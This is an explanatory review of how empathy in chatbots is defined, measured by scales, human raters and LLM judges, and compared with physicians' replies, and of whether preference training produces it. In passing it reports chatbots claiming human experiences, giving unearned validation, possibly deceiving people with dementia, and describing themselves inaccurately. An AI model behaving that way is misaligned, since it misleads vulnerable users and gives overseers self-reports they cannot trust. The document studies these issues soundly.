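# Empathy in conversational AI: how it is measured, whether human-feedback training causes it, and whether it helps patients

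## What it can mean to call a chatbot empathetic

Chatbots are programs that answer people in ordinary language. The best known today, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose assistants that will fix a spreadsheet formula or answer a message about a divorce or a frightening diagnosis. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (Association for Psychological Science, 2026) reports recent surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. Readers who compare chatbot replies with ones written by humans, including doctors, often call the chatbot's more empathetic. Whether that judgment supports a conclusion about the chatbot or its users depends on the conclusion and on what the readers meant by "empathetic".

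Suppose a woman types this message late one afternoon: "The clinic said they'd ring today with my biopsy result and they haven't. I can't stop shaking. I just screamed at my daughter over a cup." One reply consoles her: "I'm so sorry. Waiting for news like this is agonising, and of course you're on edge. Losing your temper once doesn't make you a bad mother. I'm here with you." Another is mostly practical: "Ring them now, before they close, and ask for the nurse who handles results. Then tell your daughter you're waiting for a phone call and it isn't her fault. She'll have noticed something is wrong." A friend or a chatbot could have written either reply.

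### Four claims about one reply

The consoling reply expresses more empathy. Expressed empathy depends only on whether the text has features that convey understanding or care, such as naming a feeling or restating a problem. To measure it, researchers need a written list of these features and several people who apply the list and mostly agree. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) use a list of ten, including paraphrasing and validation (telling people that their feelings or views are reasonable), and mark the exact phrases where each occurs. The practical reply would score poorly on such a count, although its writer had evidently thought about what the daughter was going through.

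Perceived empathy is how empathetic a reader judges a reply to be. Researchers measure it with ratings, which depend on who gives them. The woman waiting for her biopsy result is the recipient, while a student paid to read the exchange is a third-party rater, and the two could easily disagree about how empathetic "I'm here with you" is. Ratings also depend on who or what the reader believes wrote the reply, so anyone citing a rating has to know what the researchers told the raters about the author.

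The consoling reply might calm the woman, who then spends the evening waiting, while the practical one might get her the result by five o'clock. Or the practical one might leave her too agitated to pick up the phone. Raters who see only the two texts cannot know which of these happened. Clinically useful empathy is empathy that improves a health outcome, or a step known to lead to one, for the person receiving it. To show it, researchers would have to randomly assign people in her position to different kinds of reply, then record whether they rang, how they slept and whether they turned up for treatment.

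Calling a chatbot empathetic can also mean that it feels for the user. Felt empathy is sharing or being moved by another's feeling, and a language model's wording can't establish it, because developers train the model to produce suitable wording. *That Breaks My Heart* (Oliver, 2026) examines how four chatbots respond as if they had emotions of their own, using twelve conversations with each. A chatbot's denial that it has feelings is no better as evidence, because training shapes denials too. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatGPT replies that included both words of shared feeling and an explicit statement that it cannot share feelings the way humans do. Better evidence would combine an examination of the model's internal processes with an accepted theory of which processes involve feeling. Researchers can partly examine those processes and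 have found representations of emotions inside models. But a representation of fear might function without the model feeling fear, and no theory of feeling is generally accepted, so whether these systems feel anything is an open question.

### Psychologists' definitions describe the empathiser

"Empathy is not hard to define; it's too easy," the psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science. He added that everybody has a definition and nobody agrees. Davis and his co-authors attribute this to researchers treating different processes as the same because both are called "empathy" (the "jingle fallacy") and giving different names to the same process (the "jangle fallacy"). When people hear that AI provides empathy, Davis advises them to ask which kind.

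Many psychologists divide empathy into three components, which Weisz and Cikara (2021) describe in *Strategic Regulation of Empathy*. Experience sharing is vicariously feeling another person's emotional state. Perspective taking is considering what the other person thinks and is going through. Empathic concern is the desire to promote that person's well-being or relieve their suffering. A parent whose child has fought with a friend will probably hurt too, understand why the child is upset and want to cheer her up. If the child is crying because she can't have a second bowl of ice cream, the parent still understands and wants to cheer her up, but doesn't share much of the pain.

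The components of empathy are also associated with different outcomes. In the studies that Weisz and Cikara review, experience sharing may raise the risk of burnout among doctors and other carers, especially when it turns into distress of their own, while empathic concern is associated with a lower risk. In one negotiation experiment, taking the other side's perspective helped people strike a good bargain, but feeling concern for the other side made them do worse. So a finding about one component can't be assumed to apply to the others, whether in people or in chatbots.

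All three happen in the person who empathises, and psychologists have mostly measured them by asking that person. A typical questionnaire item reads "It upsets me to see someone being treated disrespectfully". Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *SENSE-7* that this method is hard to transfer to AI, since nobody can meaningfully interview a system about its "trait empathy". A chatbot's answer to such an item would be generated text, like the rest of its output.

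Chatbots only partly meet these definitions. In *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024) expect AI to do quite well at the most basic form of perspective taking, recognising what someone feels, but they do not credit it with experience sharing or genuine concern. On that view, it is odd that people in many studies rate chatbot replies as highly empathetic. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe this gap between the theories and the ratings.

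### Received empathy

One way around this problem is to start with the person receiving the empathy. In *The empathy cycle*, Barrett-Lennard (1981) divided empathy between two people into phases: the listener inwardly resonates with what the speaker is going through, the listener communicates that understanding, and the speaker receives it (or doesn't), after which the cycle starts again. He saw "room for considerable slippage" between the phases and expected measures taken at different phases to agree only moderately. For example, a therapist can be moved without showing it, or show it without the client noticing.

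A chatbot may feel nothing at all, yet the person reading its text may still feel understood. For this reason, *What LLMpathy can tell us about received empathy* shifts attention from those who give empathy to how recipients perceive it ("LLMpathy" is the paper's word for what large language models express). This raises questions that traditional theories overlook, and the paper gives the example of recipients' concern with maintaining their self-esteem. The woman waiting for her result might hear "doesn't make you a bad mother" as kindness, or as the first suggestion that day that she could be one.

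Suh and colleagues redefine the emotional side of empathy as whether the user perceives that the system has correctly understood their feelings, and they call any inner mechanism of resonance irrelevant to their scale. Definitions of empathy in medicine give this approach some support. The review protocol *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, from May 2026, notes that these definitions tend to ask only that a clinician understand a patient's feelings and communicate that understanding, so the objection that "it cannot feel" holds a chatbot to a stricter standard than medicine usually applies.

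Received empathy can be measured in the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote the reply. But the term gives another meaning to a word that was already ambiguous. Finding high received empathy does not refute the claim that machines do not empathise, because that claim is about the machine rather than the recipient's experience.

### The case that AI cannot empathise

Two versions of the denial matter most, and they rest on different grounds.

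In a short comment, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), the psychologist Anat Perry observes that people like AI-written empathy until they learn its source. She gives two reasons, which Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) quote and dispute in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*. The first is that knowing a machine produced the words destroys any sense that someone is sharing one's pain or joy. The second is that human empathy is valuable partly because it is scarce. Rubin, Perry and colleagues explain that people have limited time and emotional energy, tend to avoid empathising when they can, and save it for those close to them, so choosing to empathise with someone shows that the person matters. A chatbot gives up nothing by replying, and would offer the next user the same warmth. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry adds that empathy from a person leads the recipient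 to expect closeness and commitment later on, and that this signal weakens once empathy becomes effortless or automated.

Perry's case is largely about the people who receive empathy, so much of it can be tested. The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern make a stronger claim in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021). They argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both", and that better design or more computing power would not change this. They limit the argument to medical care.

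Patients hold back parts of their history until they sense that the doctor is emotionally attuned to them, follow treatment more often when they trust the doctor, and cope better with a cancer diagnosis when they sense that the doctor is with them. Montemayor and colleagues say that each of these benefits depends on the patient experiencing the clinician's empathy as it happens. The clinician achieves this by letting her own emotional resonance guide her in imagining what the moment is like for this particular patient.

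Next they argue that no AI can do the same, because empathy is more immediate than observing signs and matching them to states. People don't find out that they are sad by noticing that their head hangs, or that a friend is sad by matching the friend's face to a record of their own states. AI, on this account, can only do the matching. It represents a patient's situation and applies some rule or inference to it.

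They also reject settling for a good imitation, which they call "empathy\*". They argue that attention that really serves a patient must come from an intention to help, which AI lacks, so its output helps only by accident. They also object on ethical grounds. A person with dementia may mistake the imitation for real empathy, which is deception. Patients who know they are using a machine may benefit from it as they would from a "smart journal", but marketing that as empathy misleads the public and leads patients to expect less from human carers.

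Montemayor and colleagues say expressly that empathy requires no particular inner experience, and that even a conscious machine on a non-biological base would fail because it would lack the right motivation. Their argument therefore depends on their claims about attention and motive, not on whether machines are conscious, and those claims have weak spots. They assert, more than argue, that AI can only match expressions to stored states, and they did so before the present assistants existed. "By accident" is also a strange description of a system that gives useful replies reliably because its developers trained it to. They could answer that reliability is still not care, which seems right, but then the remaining dispute is about what should be called empathy. The ethical objection still holds, because deceiving a patient with dementia is no better if the machine is good at it.

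### The reply: study the recipient

Inzlicht and colleagues write throughout about "expressions of empathy" and ask when these help the people who receive them and when they do harm, without taking a position on whether AI can empathise. People get absorbed in television characters they know are fictional, and something similar may let them feel cared for by a chatbot they know is a program. Their title praises empathic AI, but they also call undisclosed use dishonest and manipulative, and they treat Perry's point about feeling uniquely important as an open empirical question.

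This does not refute Montemayor and colleagues' argument about the machine, which leaves open whether the woman with the biopsy sleeps better. But it does mean they cannot draw a conclusion they need about chatbots from the clinical studies they rely on. Those studies found benefits where patients felt that a human clinician was with them. Whether patients can feel enough of that with a chatbot, and benefit from it, is an empirical question. Montemayor and colleagues briefly acknowledge this when they say that their low expectations for openly artificial empathy need testing.

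Tagesson and Stenseke, philosophers at Lund University, go further and argue that recipients' attitudes can't decide whether artificial empathy is genuine, because a parent's empathy has value whether or not the child believes in it, and attitudes towards machines may change. They cite an experiment in which people found an AI more empathetic when researchers had led them to believe it had caring motives. Since this shows how easily beliefs about an AI change how empathetic it seems, it is as much a reason to distrust the ratings as to trust the machine. Against the argument from scarcity, they cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic. They suppose that recipients would not think this empathy any less genuine, but they offer no data on that point, which is the one that matters here. Their most interesting suggestion is that developers could tune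 a system to a single person, so that it would not be equally warm to everyone.

Perry's objection probably applies more to replies that express shared feeling or concern than to those that show understanding. "I'm here with you" requires somebody to be there, unlike practical advice such as "Ask for the nurse who handles results". In an experiment summarised by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, AI wrote replies that each stressed one component of empathy. Participants rated replies that showed understanding almost the same whether they believed a human or an AI had written them, but they rated replies that expressed shared feeling or concern higher when they believed the author was human.

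The chatbot's purpose also matters. In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024), Jana Schaich Borg and Hannah Read contrast an AI care assistant with uses such as mental health therapy and long-term treatment of chronic illness, where feeling truly cared for is associated with better health and many consider it essential. The two camps have meanwhile moved closer together. Perry and Michael Inzlicht both co-wrote a 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, which accepts that people rate AI's language higher in empathy than human language, and that they rate any given text lower when they believe an AI wrote it.

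### From ELIZA to trained assistants

Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *The Illusion of Empathy?* that designers have built conversational programs to elicit or project empathy "from ELIZA to Alexa". The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA and described it in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in what a person typed and turned the sentence into a question or a prompt to go on, so a mention of one's mother might bring an invitation to talk about the family. It had no model of what a mother is, but people confided in it, and Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it.

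Later researchers, as Suh and colleagues recount, built robots and on-screen characters that modelled human-like emotional states and displayed them through facial expression, gesture and tone of voice. Others used examples of human conversation. In 2019 Hannah Rashkin and colleagues released EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of about 25,000 conversations between paid online participants. In each conversation, one person received an emotion word and described a time when they had felt that way, while the other, who had not seen the word, listened and replied. A model could learn to respond by imitating the listeners. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people brought their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot rather than one built specifically to be empathetic.

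Developers make such an assistant in stages. They first train a base model on an enormous collection of human writing, from which it learns only to predict text. Given the message about the biopsy, the base model may continue it as if it were the woman, or produce the kind or cruel replies she might have received on an internet forum. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example replies, and it begins to answer as an assistant.

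The developers then collect preference data. An annotator sees two replies to the same message, such as the consoling one and the practical one, and picks the better. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores the assistant's replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the same sort of choices, making the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

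The annotator in this process is normally a third-party rater, not the woman waiting for a biopsy result, and never learns whether she rang the clinic. The annotator judges how good a reply looks, which is close to perceived empathy but some way from clinical usefulness. These judgements may not be what makes chatbots sound empathetic. In the Association for Psychological Science's article, the psychologist Mark Thornton attributes the effect to the human writing that models learn from. A model blends the consolation of countless people, much as an average of many guesses beats most of the single ones, so "we are getting a synthesis of human empathy". If Thornton is right, much of the warmth could be there before any annotator chooses between two replies, and only a comparison of the same model before and after each stage of training could show how much those choices add.

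## Choosing a scale and a rater

An empathy score records a rater's answer to a question about a reply, so it can change with the question or the rater even when the reply stays the same. In *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, Concannon and Tomalin (2023) surveyed the available measures, found none that was widely accepted, and concluded that it is usually impossible to tell which of two systems conveys more empathy.

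### Scales and their items

The shortest scale is a single item. In the study that introduced EmpatheticDialogues, crowdworkers (people paid small sums for short online tasks) rated from 1 to 5 how much a listener's replies showed an understanding of the speaker's feelings. Two other items covered relevance and fluency. Medical researchers have often written their own single items without validating them (checking that they measure what they are meant to measure).

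A single item is quick to score, but a 3 doesn't show what the reply lacked. *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems* (Sesagiri Raamkumar and Loh, 2024) proposes separate questions, scored from 1 to 5, such as whether the reply sounds judgemental and whether it tries to console. The wording of an item can also affect scores. If the item is about whether the system "understands", a rater who believes that no machine understands anything may mark down a reply for that reason alone. Concannon and Tomalin also doubt that fluency should be one of the qualities rated, since someone close to tears may stumble over every word and still come across as deeply empathetic.

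The Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, published by Stewart Mercer and colleagues in 2004, is a questionnaire that patients fill in after seeing a doctor. Patients score ten items from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), so totals run from 10 to 50. The items cover listening, compassion, explaining things clearly and making a plan with the patient, so the practical reply to the woman waiting for her biopsy result could score well. One item is about whether the doctor was "really listening", explained partly as not looking at the notes or the computer, which makes no sense for a chatbot. Concannon and Tomalin conclude that researchers have to adapt CARE and similar scales before using them on dialogue systems, and an adapted scale needs validating again.

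EPITOME, which Ashish Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2020 for peer support on mental health forums, is a scheme for labelling text. An annotator gives each reply 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on three dimensions. Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, illustrate the levels with these phrases:

| Dimension | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
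| Emotional reactions: warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sorry for you" |
| Interpretations: an understanding of what the person feels | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: an attempt to learn more | "What happened" | "Are you feeling lonely right now?" |

The consoling reply to the woman would probably score 2 for emotional reactions and 2 for interpretations, but 0 for explorations, because it contains no question. The practical reply also contains no question and might score 0 on all three.

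EPITOME measures expressed empathy. To measure perceived empathy, Concannon and Tomalin adapted a scale that observers use to rate therapists. An observer reads a whole conversation with a chatbot and rates ten qualities, such as warmth and responsiveness, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extensively). They added an item on whether the chatbot avoids claims that the user knows must be false. A chatbot that recommends chamomile tea because "it often helps me when I can't sleep" would lose points. They had not validated the scale when they published it. Other scales, including SENSE-7, record the user's own view.

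A feature that raises the score on one scale can lower it on another. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used both a nine-item scale of perceived empathy, on which practical advice counts as a form of support, and their own six-item scale, Lend an Ear, on which unsolicited advice counts as a fault. The woman didn't ask for advice, so "Ring them now" would gain points on the first scale and lose them on the second.

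Xu and Jiang's study of customer service also shows how much results can depend on which item raters score. Raters read conversations from a company's support records and judged, as if they were the customer, how engaged, understanding, sympathetic and helpful the human agent seemed. When the agent had expressed sympathy, the average sympathy rating was higher (3.48 out of 5, against 3.04), but the helpfulness rating was practically the same (3.87 against 3.86). Satisfaction correlated much more strongly with helpfulness (0.58) than with sympathy (0.10). Customers seeking a refund may care less about sympathy than frightened patients do, so these figures probably don't apply to medicine.

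Some developers have used engagement as a substitute for ratings. Microsoft's team, for example, measured the empathy of its chatbot XiaoIce partly by how many messages people exchanged with it in a session. Concannon and Tomalin object that people may play a computer game all day without the game being empathetic.

### Questionnaires answered by the model

Questionnaires that ask people to rate their own empathy can mislead when given to a chatbot, though a model can answer them thousands of times at little cost. One such scale, written for doctors, includes the statement "I try to think like my patients to render better care". When Concannon and Tomalin asked an older chatbot, BlenderBot 3, whether it was empathetic, it replied that of course it was, and that it was sympathetic as well. They point out that developers may have trained a system to answer such questions positively. Self-ratings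 can mislead in people too, and they cite a study in which offenders with strong psychopathic traits managed to appear as empathic as the comparison group.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether models' answers about themselves predict how they behave. Questions written for people might fit models badly, so Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed a consistent profile for each model. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies by the same models to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of these for the same qualities. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average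 model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

None of the five qualities in that study was empathy, though one, responsiveness, covered adapting to the user and engaging with them. The result is still poor by human standards. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that when a questionnaire asks people about a specific behaviour, their answers correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. It treats it as an open question when models' self-descriptions can be trusted. Another weakness, which *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) investigates, is that it's often obvious what a questionnaire item measures. A model trained to sound like a good assistant can then give the answer a good assistant would.

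Huang, Wang and Jiao (2024) also used models' answers about themselves in *Apathetic or Empathetic?*, but they looked at how a situation changed those answers. They collected more than 400 situations known to evoke one of eight unpleasant emotions, such as anger, guilt or jealousy. According to *Shachi* (2025), the tester has the model rate its current emotions on a standard questionnaire, presents a situation, then repeats the questionnaire. Huang and colleagues used answers from more than 1,200 people around the world as the baseline.

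The seven models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, generally responded appropriately to certain situations, but their changes in emotion did not closely match people's, and they failed to connect similar situations. Presenting the work, Huang (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 did badly on harder questionnaires with indirect items because it could not link two situations that evoke the same emotion.

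"Emotional alignment", the phrase in Huang and colleagues' subtitle, describes this test better than "empathy", the word they use for what it measures. A model does well if the emotions it reports change as people's do. For example, it should report about as much fear as people do when a biopsy result is overdue. The test doesn't ask the model to reply to anyone, so a model could match human fear exactly and still write something useless to a frightened person. For the same reason, a low score wouldn't show that a model writes poor replies. The test also has the same weakness as any other self-description when used as evidence of felt empathy.

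### Agreement between raters

When people rate the replies instead, they often disagree. If their scores differ widely, a reply's average score depends as much on who rated it as on the reply itself. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which shows how much two raters agree beyond chance.

Suppose that two raters read 100 replies and mark whether each one explores the person's feelings. Each rater says yes to 10 replies. They both say yes to 4 and both say no to 84, so they agree on 88. But two raters who each said yes to a random tenth of the replies would agree on about 82 of them, nearly always by both saying no. Kappa divides the agreement beyond luck by the most there could have been:

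(0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Now suppose that each rater says yes to half the replies and they again agree on 88. They would agree on only 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.76. The same 88% agreement is mediocre in the first case and good in the second. Similarly, Xu and Jiang's raters agreed on 90% of their judgements, but their kappa was 0.62.

On a scale with several points, a small disagreement between raters should count for less than a large one. Weighted kappa does this, usually by squaring the gap between scores, so a 4 against a 5 gets a penalty of 1 and a 1 against a 5 gets a penalty of 16. It also penalises a steady difference in generosity, which a correlation can miss. A rater who always gives one point more than a colleague still correlates perfectly with that colleague.

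The textbook cut-off for "substantial" agreement, a kappa above 0.6, is arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues instead compare raters' agreement with the agreement experts reach on the same question. If experts can't agree, the question is probably too vague for anyone to answer reliably.

### Recipients, experts and strangers

Kumar and colleagues took 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four collections, in which one person shares a problem and another, always a human, responds. The collections came with the EmpatheticDialogues items, the EPITOME dimensions, the nine perceived-empathy items and the six Lend an Ear items, respectively. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, answered all 21 questions with little or no training in the scales. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 among the experts and 0.33 between the experts and crowdworkers.

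Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts marked as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the other three marked the remark as validating, encouraging the person to say more, and showing understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters may give credit for good intentions, whereas the experts judged the words.

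Experts' ratings are not necessarily closer than crowdworkers' to what the recipient felt. For six of the perceived-empathy items, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had shared the problem. Crowdworkers agreed with these recipients moderately at best (a median kappa of 0.33), and experts hardly at all (0.11). Crowdworkers may have agreed more because both groups tended to rate generously; recipients mostly chose 5, 6 or 7 out of 7. This generosity is a reason to distrust a high average from recipients, but it doesn't make experts a good substitute for them.

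Lay raters may be better at comparing than at scoring. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), much the same team asked participants to choose between two conversations at a time. Kumar and colleagues report that participants reliably judged replies that met the experts' criteria to be more expressive of empathy.

Recipients are hard to use as raters in practice. Each conversation has only one, and a chatbot may answer the same message differently the next time, so no second recipient can rate the same exchange. Concannon and Tomalin prefer outside observers because several can rate the same transcript, which lets researchers measure how far they agree.

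Clinicians have the knowledge, which the other raters lack, to tell whether advice is safe and whether a reply has missed a symptom. Projects such as CounselBench collect ratings from mental health professionals. But a clinician reading a transcript is still a third party. The experts in Kumar and colleagues' study had low agreement with recipients, but they were communication scholars, so the result may not hold for doctors or therapists. It is still a good reason to check whether clinicians' ratings match recipients'.

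Even among lay raters, scores can differ by age and education. *The Pursuit of Empathy* (BN; Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) had 116 American adults rate replies to invented messages from people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and eight much smaller models wrote the replies. People over 60 gave one of the small models an average of 3.66 out of 5, and younger people gave it 3.51. The standardised mean difference was 0.16 (the gap between the two averages divided by the two groups' pooled standard deviation). People with graduate degrees rated two other models lower than people without them did, by 0.26 and 0.20 standard deviations. Men's and women's ratings did not differ.

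BN and colleagues think older people valued steady reassurance with a simple next step, and that graduates disliked vague phrasing. They inferred this from reading the replies and did not test those features in an experiment. The differences between groups are small, and individuals varied far more than groups did. The quality checks also compared participants' ratings with reference ratings from a language model, which may have screened out some people with unusual tastes. Still, a difference of this size could change which of two similarly rated chatbots scores higher if one study recruited students and another recruited pensioners.

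The same study gives a reason not to replace human raters with automatic similarity measures. Training the small models on example replies generally made their output more similar to the reference replies, but human raters preferred the trained version in 22 comparisons and the untrained version in 26.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to score another system's replies. Kumar and colleagues gave the 21 questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used Gemini for their main results. These are the weighted kappas for seven of the questions:

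| Question | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply explore the person's feelings? (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Does it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Does it give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Would it make the person feel cared for? | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Does it communicate understanding? (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
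| Does it show an understanding of feelings? (single item) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Across all 21 items, Gemini's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, about the same as the experts' agreement with one another. For all raters, agreement was highest on items about visible features, such as asking questions and giving advice. Agreement was poor on the single item about empathy, which is a concern for the many studies that rely on one such item.

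The comparison is somewhat tilted in Gemini's favor, because each expert's ratings were compared with another individual expert's, while Gemini's were compared with the median of all three, which smooths out personal quirks. Gemini also received three examples that the experts had scored and a long guide to empathic communication. The guide recommends validating feelings before offering solutions and asking permission before giving advice. A judge that follows it would mark down "Ring them now, before they close", whatever the woman herself thought of it.

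Gemini's weakest area was spotting dismissive replies, and the other two models were no better at it. Catching these replies is especially important when an LLM judge is used as a safety check. The scales also have no question, among their 21, about whether the validation was deserved. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, the co-author Matthew Groh warns against replies such as "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you". Such a reply could score highly for validation even if it were false.

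All the replies in that study came from people, and judging replies from chatbots appears to be harder. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), two LLM judges largely agreed when they compared doctors' replies with replies a model had written or edited, but disagreed more when both replies came from models, probably because the two were so similar in tone. *EmplifAI* (2026), on Japanese medical dialogues, found that Gemini's scores closely matched human ratings of smaller models but not of GPT. *SPLIT* (2026), on English and Ukrainian replies, found that a panel of LLM judges was more lenient than people on empathetic accuracy and did not meaningfully agree with them on cultural fit.

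LLM judges may also share preferences with the models they score. Sesagiri Raamkumar and Loh used GPT-3.5 to check replies for empathetic behaviour, and its own replies came out best, ahead of the human ones. That ranking may have been correct, but they had no human ratings to check it against. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated 0.53 with LLM judges' scores but only 0.18 with human ratings. The statistical evidence for that difference is weak, but if it holds up, agreement between a model's self-description and an LLM judge is poor evidence of what people would think.

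The remedy is to compare the judge's scores with human ratings on the kind of reply it will score. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tested five candidate empathy judges and chose the one that agreed best with human ratings.

### Why Xu and Jiang found poor judges

In 2024 Xu and Jiang reached a much more negative conclusion, using the collection of Reddit posts and replies from which Kumar and colleagues later drew their EPITOME sample. They prompted the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to label each reply as showing no, weak or strong communication on each dimension. Its labels matched the human annotator's 65% of the time. Based on the label counts they report, always answering "no" would have matched about 68% of the time. A much smaller model they trained on the labels reached 89%.

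A model can raise its accuracy by picking the most common label, so Xu and Jiang also used macro F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. GPT-4 scored 45 out of 100 on macro F1, higher than the rule of always answering "no" would score, and the trained model scored 77.

The biggest difference between the studies is probably what counted as a correct answer. Xu and Jiang compared GPT-4 with the Reddit data's original labels, where one crowdworker with at most an hour's training had judged each reply. Kumar and colleagues compared their models with experts, but they also report how well Gemini agreed with those same crowd labels. Gemini's kappa was 0.76 with the experts and 0.31 with the crowd on explorations, and 0.59 and 0.31 on interpretations, but it was almost the same on emotional reactions (0.64 and 0.63). So GPT-4 may have done poorly partly because it disagreed with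 labels that experts would also have disputed, and the smaller model may have done well partly because it learned the crowdworkers' habits.

The scoring also differed. Macro F1 counts confusing "weak" with "strong" as a complete miss, while weighted kappa counts it as a small one. This matters here because some labels are very rare, with only 104 of about 3,100 replies having a weak exploration. Kumar and colleagues also used newer models and a much longer prompt, and deliberately included conversations with high and low scores, which makes agreement easier to detect. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

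### Matching the rater to the claim

Trained coders are the best raters of expressed empathy. Once an LLM judge's labels match theirs on a sample of the same kind of replies, it can label the rest. LLM labeling works for questions such as whether a reply explores the person's feelings, but much less well for whether it dismisses them.

For a claim about perceived empathy, the raters should come from the group whose perception the claim describes. A hospital that wants to know whether its patients feel understood should ask them about replies to their own messages. Laypeople outside the conversation can show how the public perceives the replies, if there are enough of them and the researchers report who they were. Experts and LLM judges can replace either group only after researchers check that their ratings agree with that group's.

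No rater can tell from a transcript whether empathy is felt or clinically useful. A clinician could still confirm that ringing the clinic before it closes is sound advice, and could rule out a dangerous reply.

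## Comparing model replies with human replies

In most comparisons of chatbots with people, researchers collect messages that people have sent to a doctor or a forum, along with the replies that humans wrote, and give the same messages to a chatbot. Raters then score each reply for empathy without knowing who wrote it (they are "blinded").

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a German website where medical specialists answer the public, 20 from each of five fields, including paediatrics and general surgery. They put each question to GPT-4 in a new session and asked it to write as a physician would. They also deleted phrases that would reveal the author, such as "I am an online chatbot".

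The model and the doctor answer the same message, so neither has an easier task, and blinding keeps the raters' opinions of AI from affecting the scores. But the design can't give the model and the doctor equal circumstances. The doctor may have had three minutes between appointments and may have been trying to inform more than to console. The exchange also ends after one reply, and the raters are not the people who wrote the messages.

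### 195 questions from a medical forum

The best-known comparison is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The study used 195 questions from AskDocs, a section of Reddit where verified physicians answer medical questions in their own time. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, answered the same questions. Three clinicians compared each physician's reply with ChatGPT's, making 585 evaluations in total. They chose the better reply and rated both from 1 to 5 for the quality of the information and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided".

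*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The clinicians preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of evaluations. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic (a 4 or a 5), but only 4.6% of the physicians'. They also rated the information in 78.5% of the chatbot's replies as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'.

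It is tempting to conclude that the chatbot was ten times as empathetic. But the percentages only count replies that reached a 4, and most of the chatbot's replies didn't reach it either. The average ratings differed by about 1.5 points, according to Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*. (Richter and colleagues call the tenfold ratio an odds ratio, which is a slip. The odds ratio for these two percentages is about 17.)

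*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) includes one of the questions with both replies. The writer is a 28-year-old whose cardiologist is checking for a narrowed aorta, and who is "freaking out" after reading that people who went without treatment in infancy live to 35 on average. The physician expresses sympathy, explains that the figure covers people who never get treatment, and adds, "YOU are not a statistic." The chatbot calls the anxiety understandable, describes the condition and its treatment, and recommends talking to the cardiologist and perhaps a mental health professional, but does not mention the figure of 35.

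In this case the physician arguably showed a better grasp of what had frightened the patient. But most of the physicians wrote far less than this one. The physicians' replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for the chatbot's.

### Pooling the comparisons

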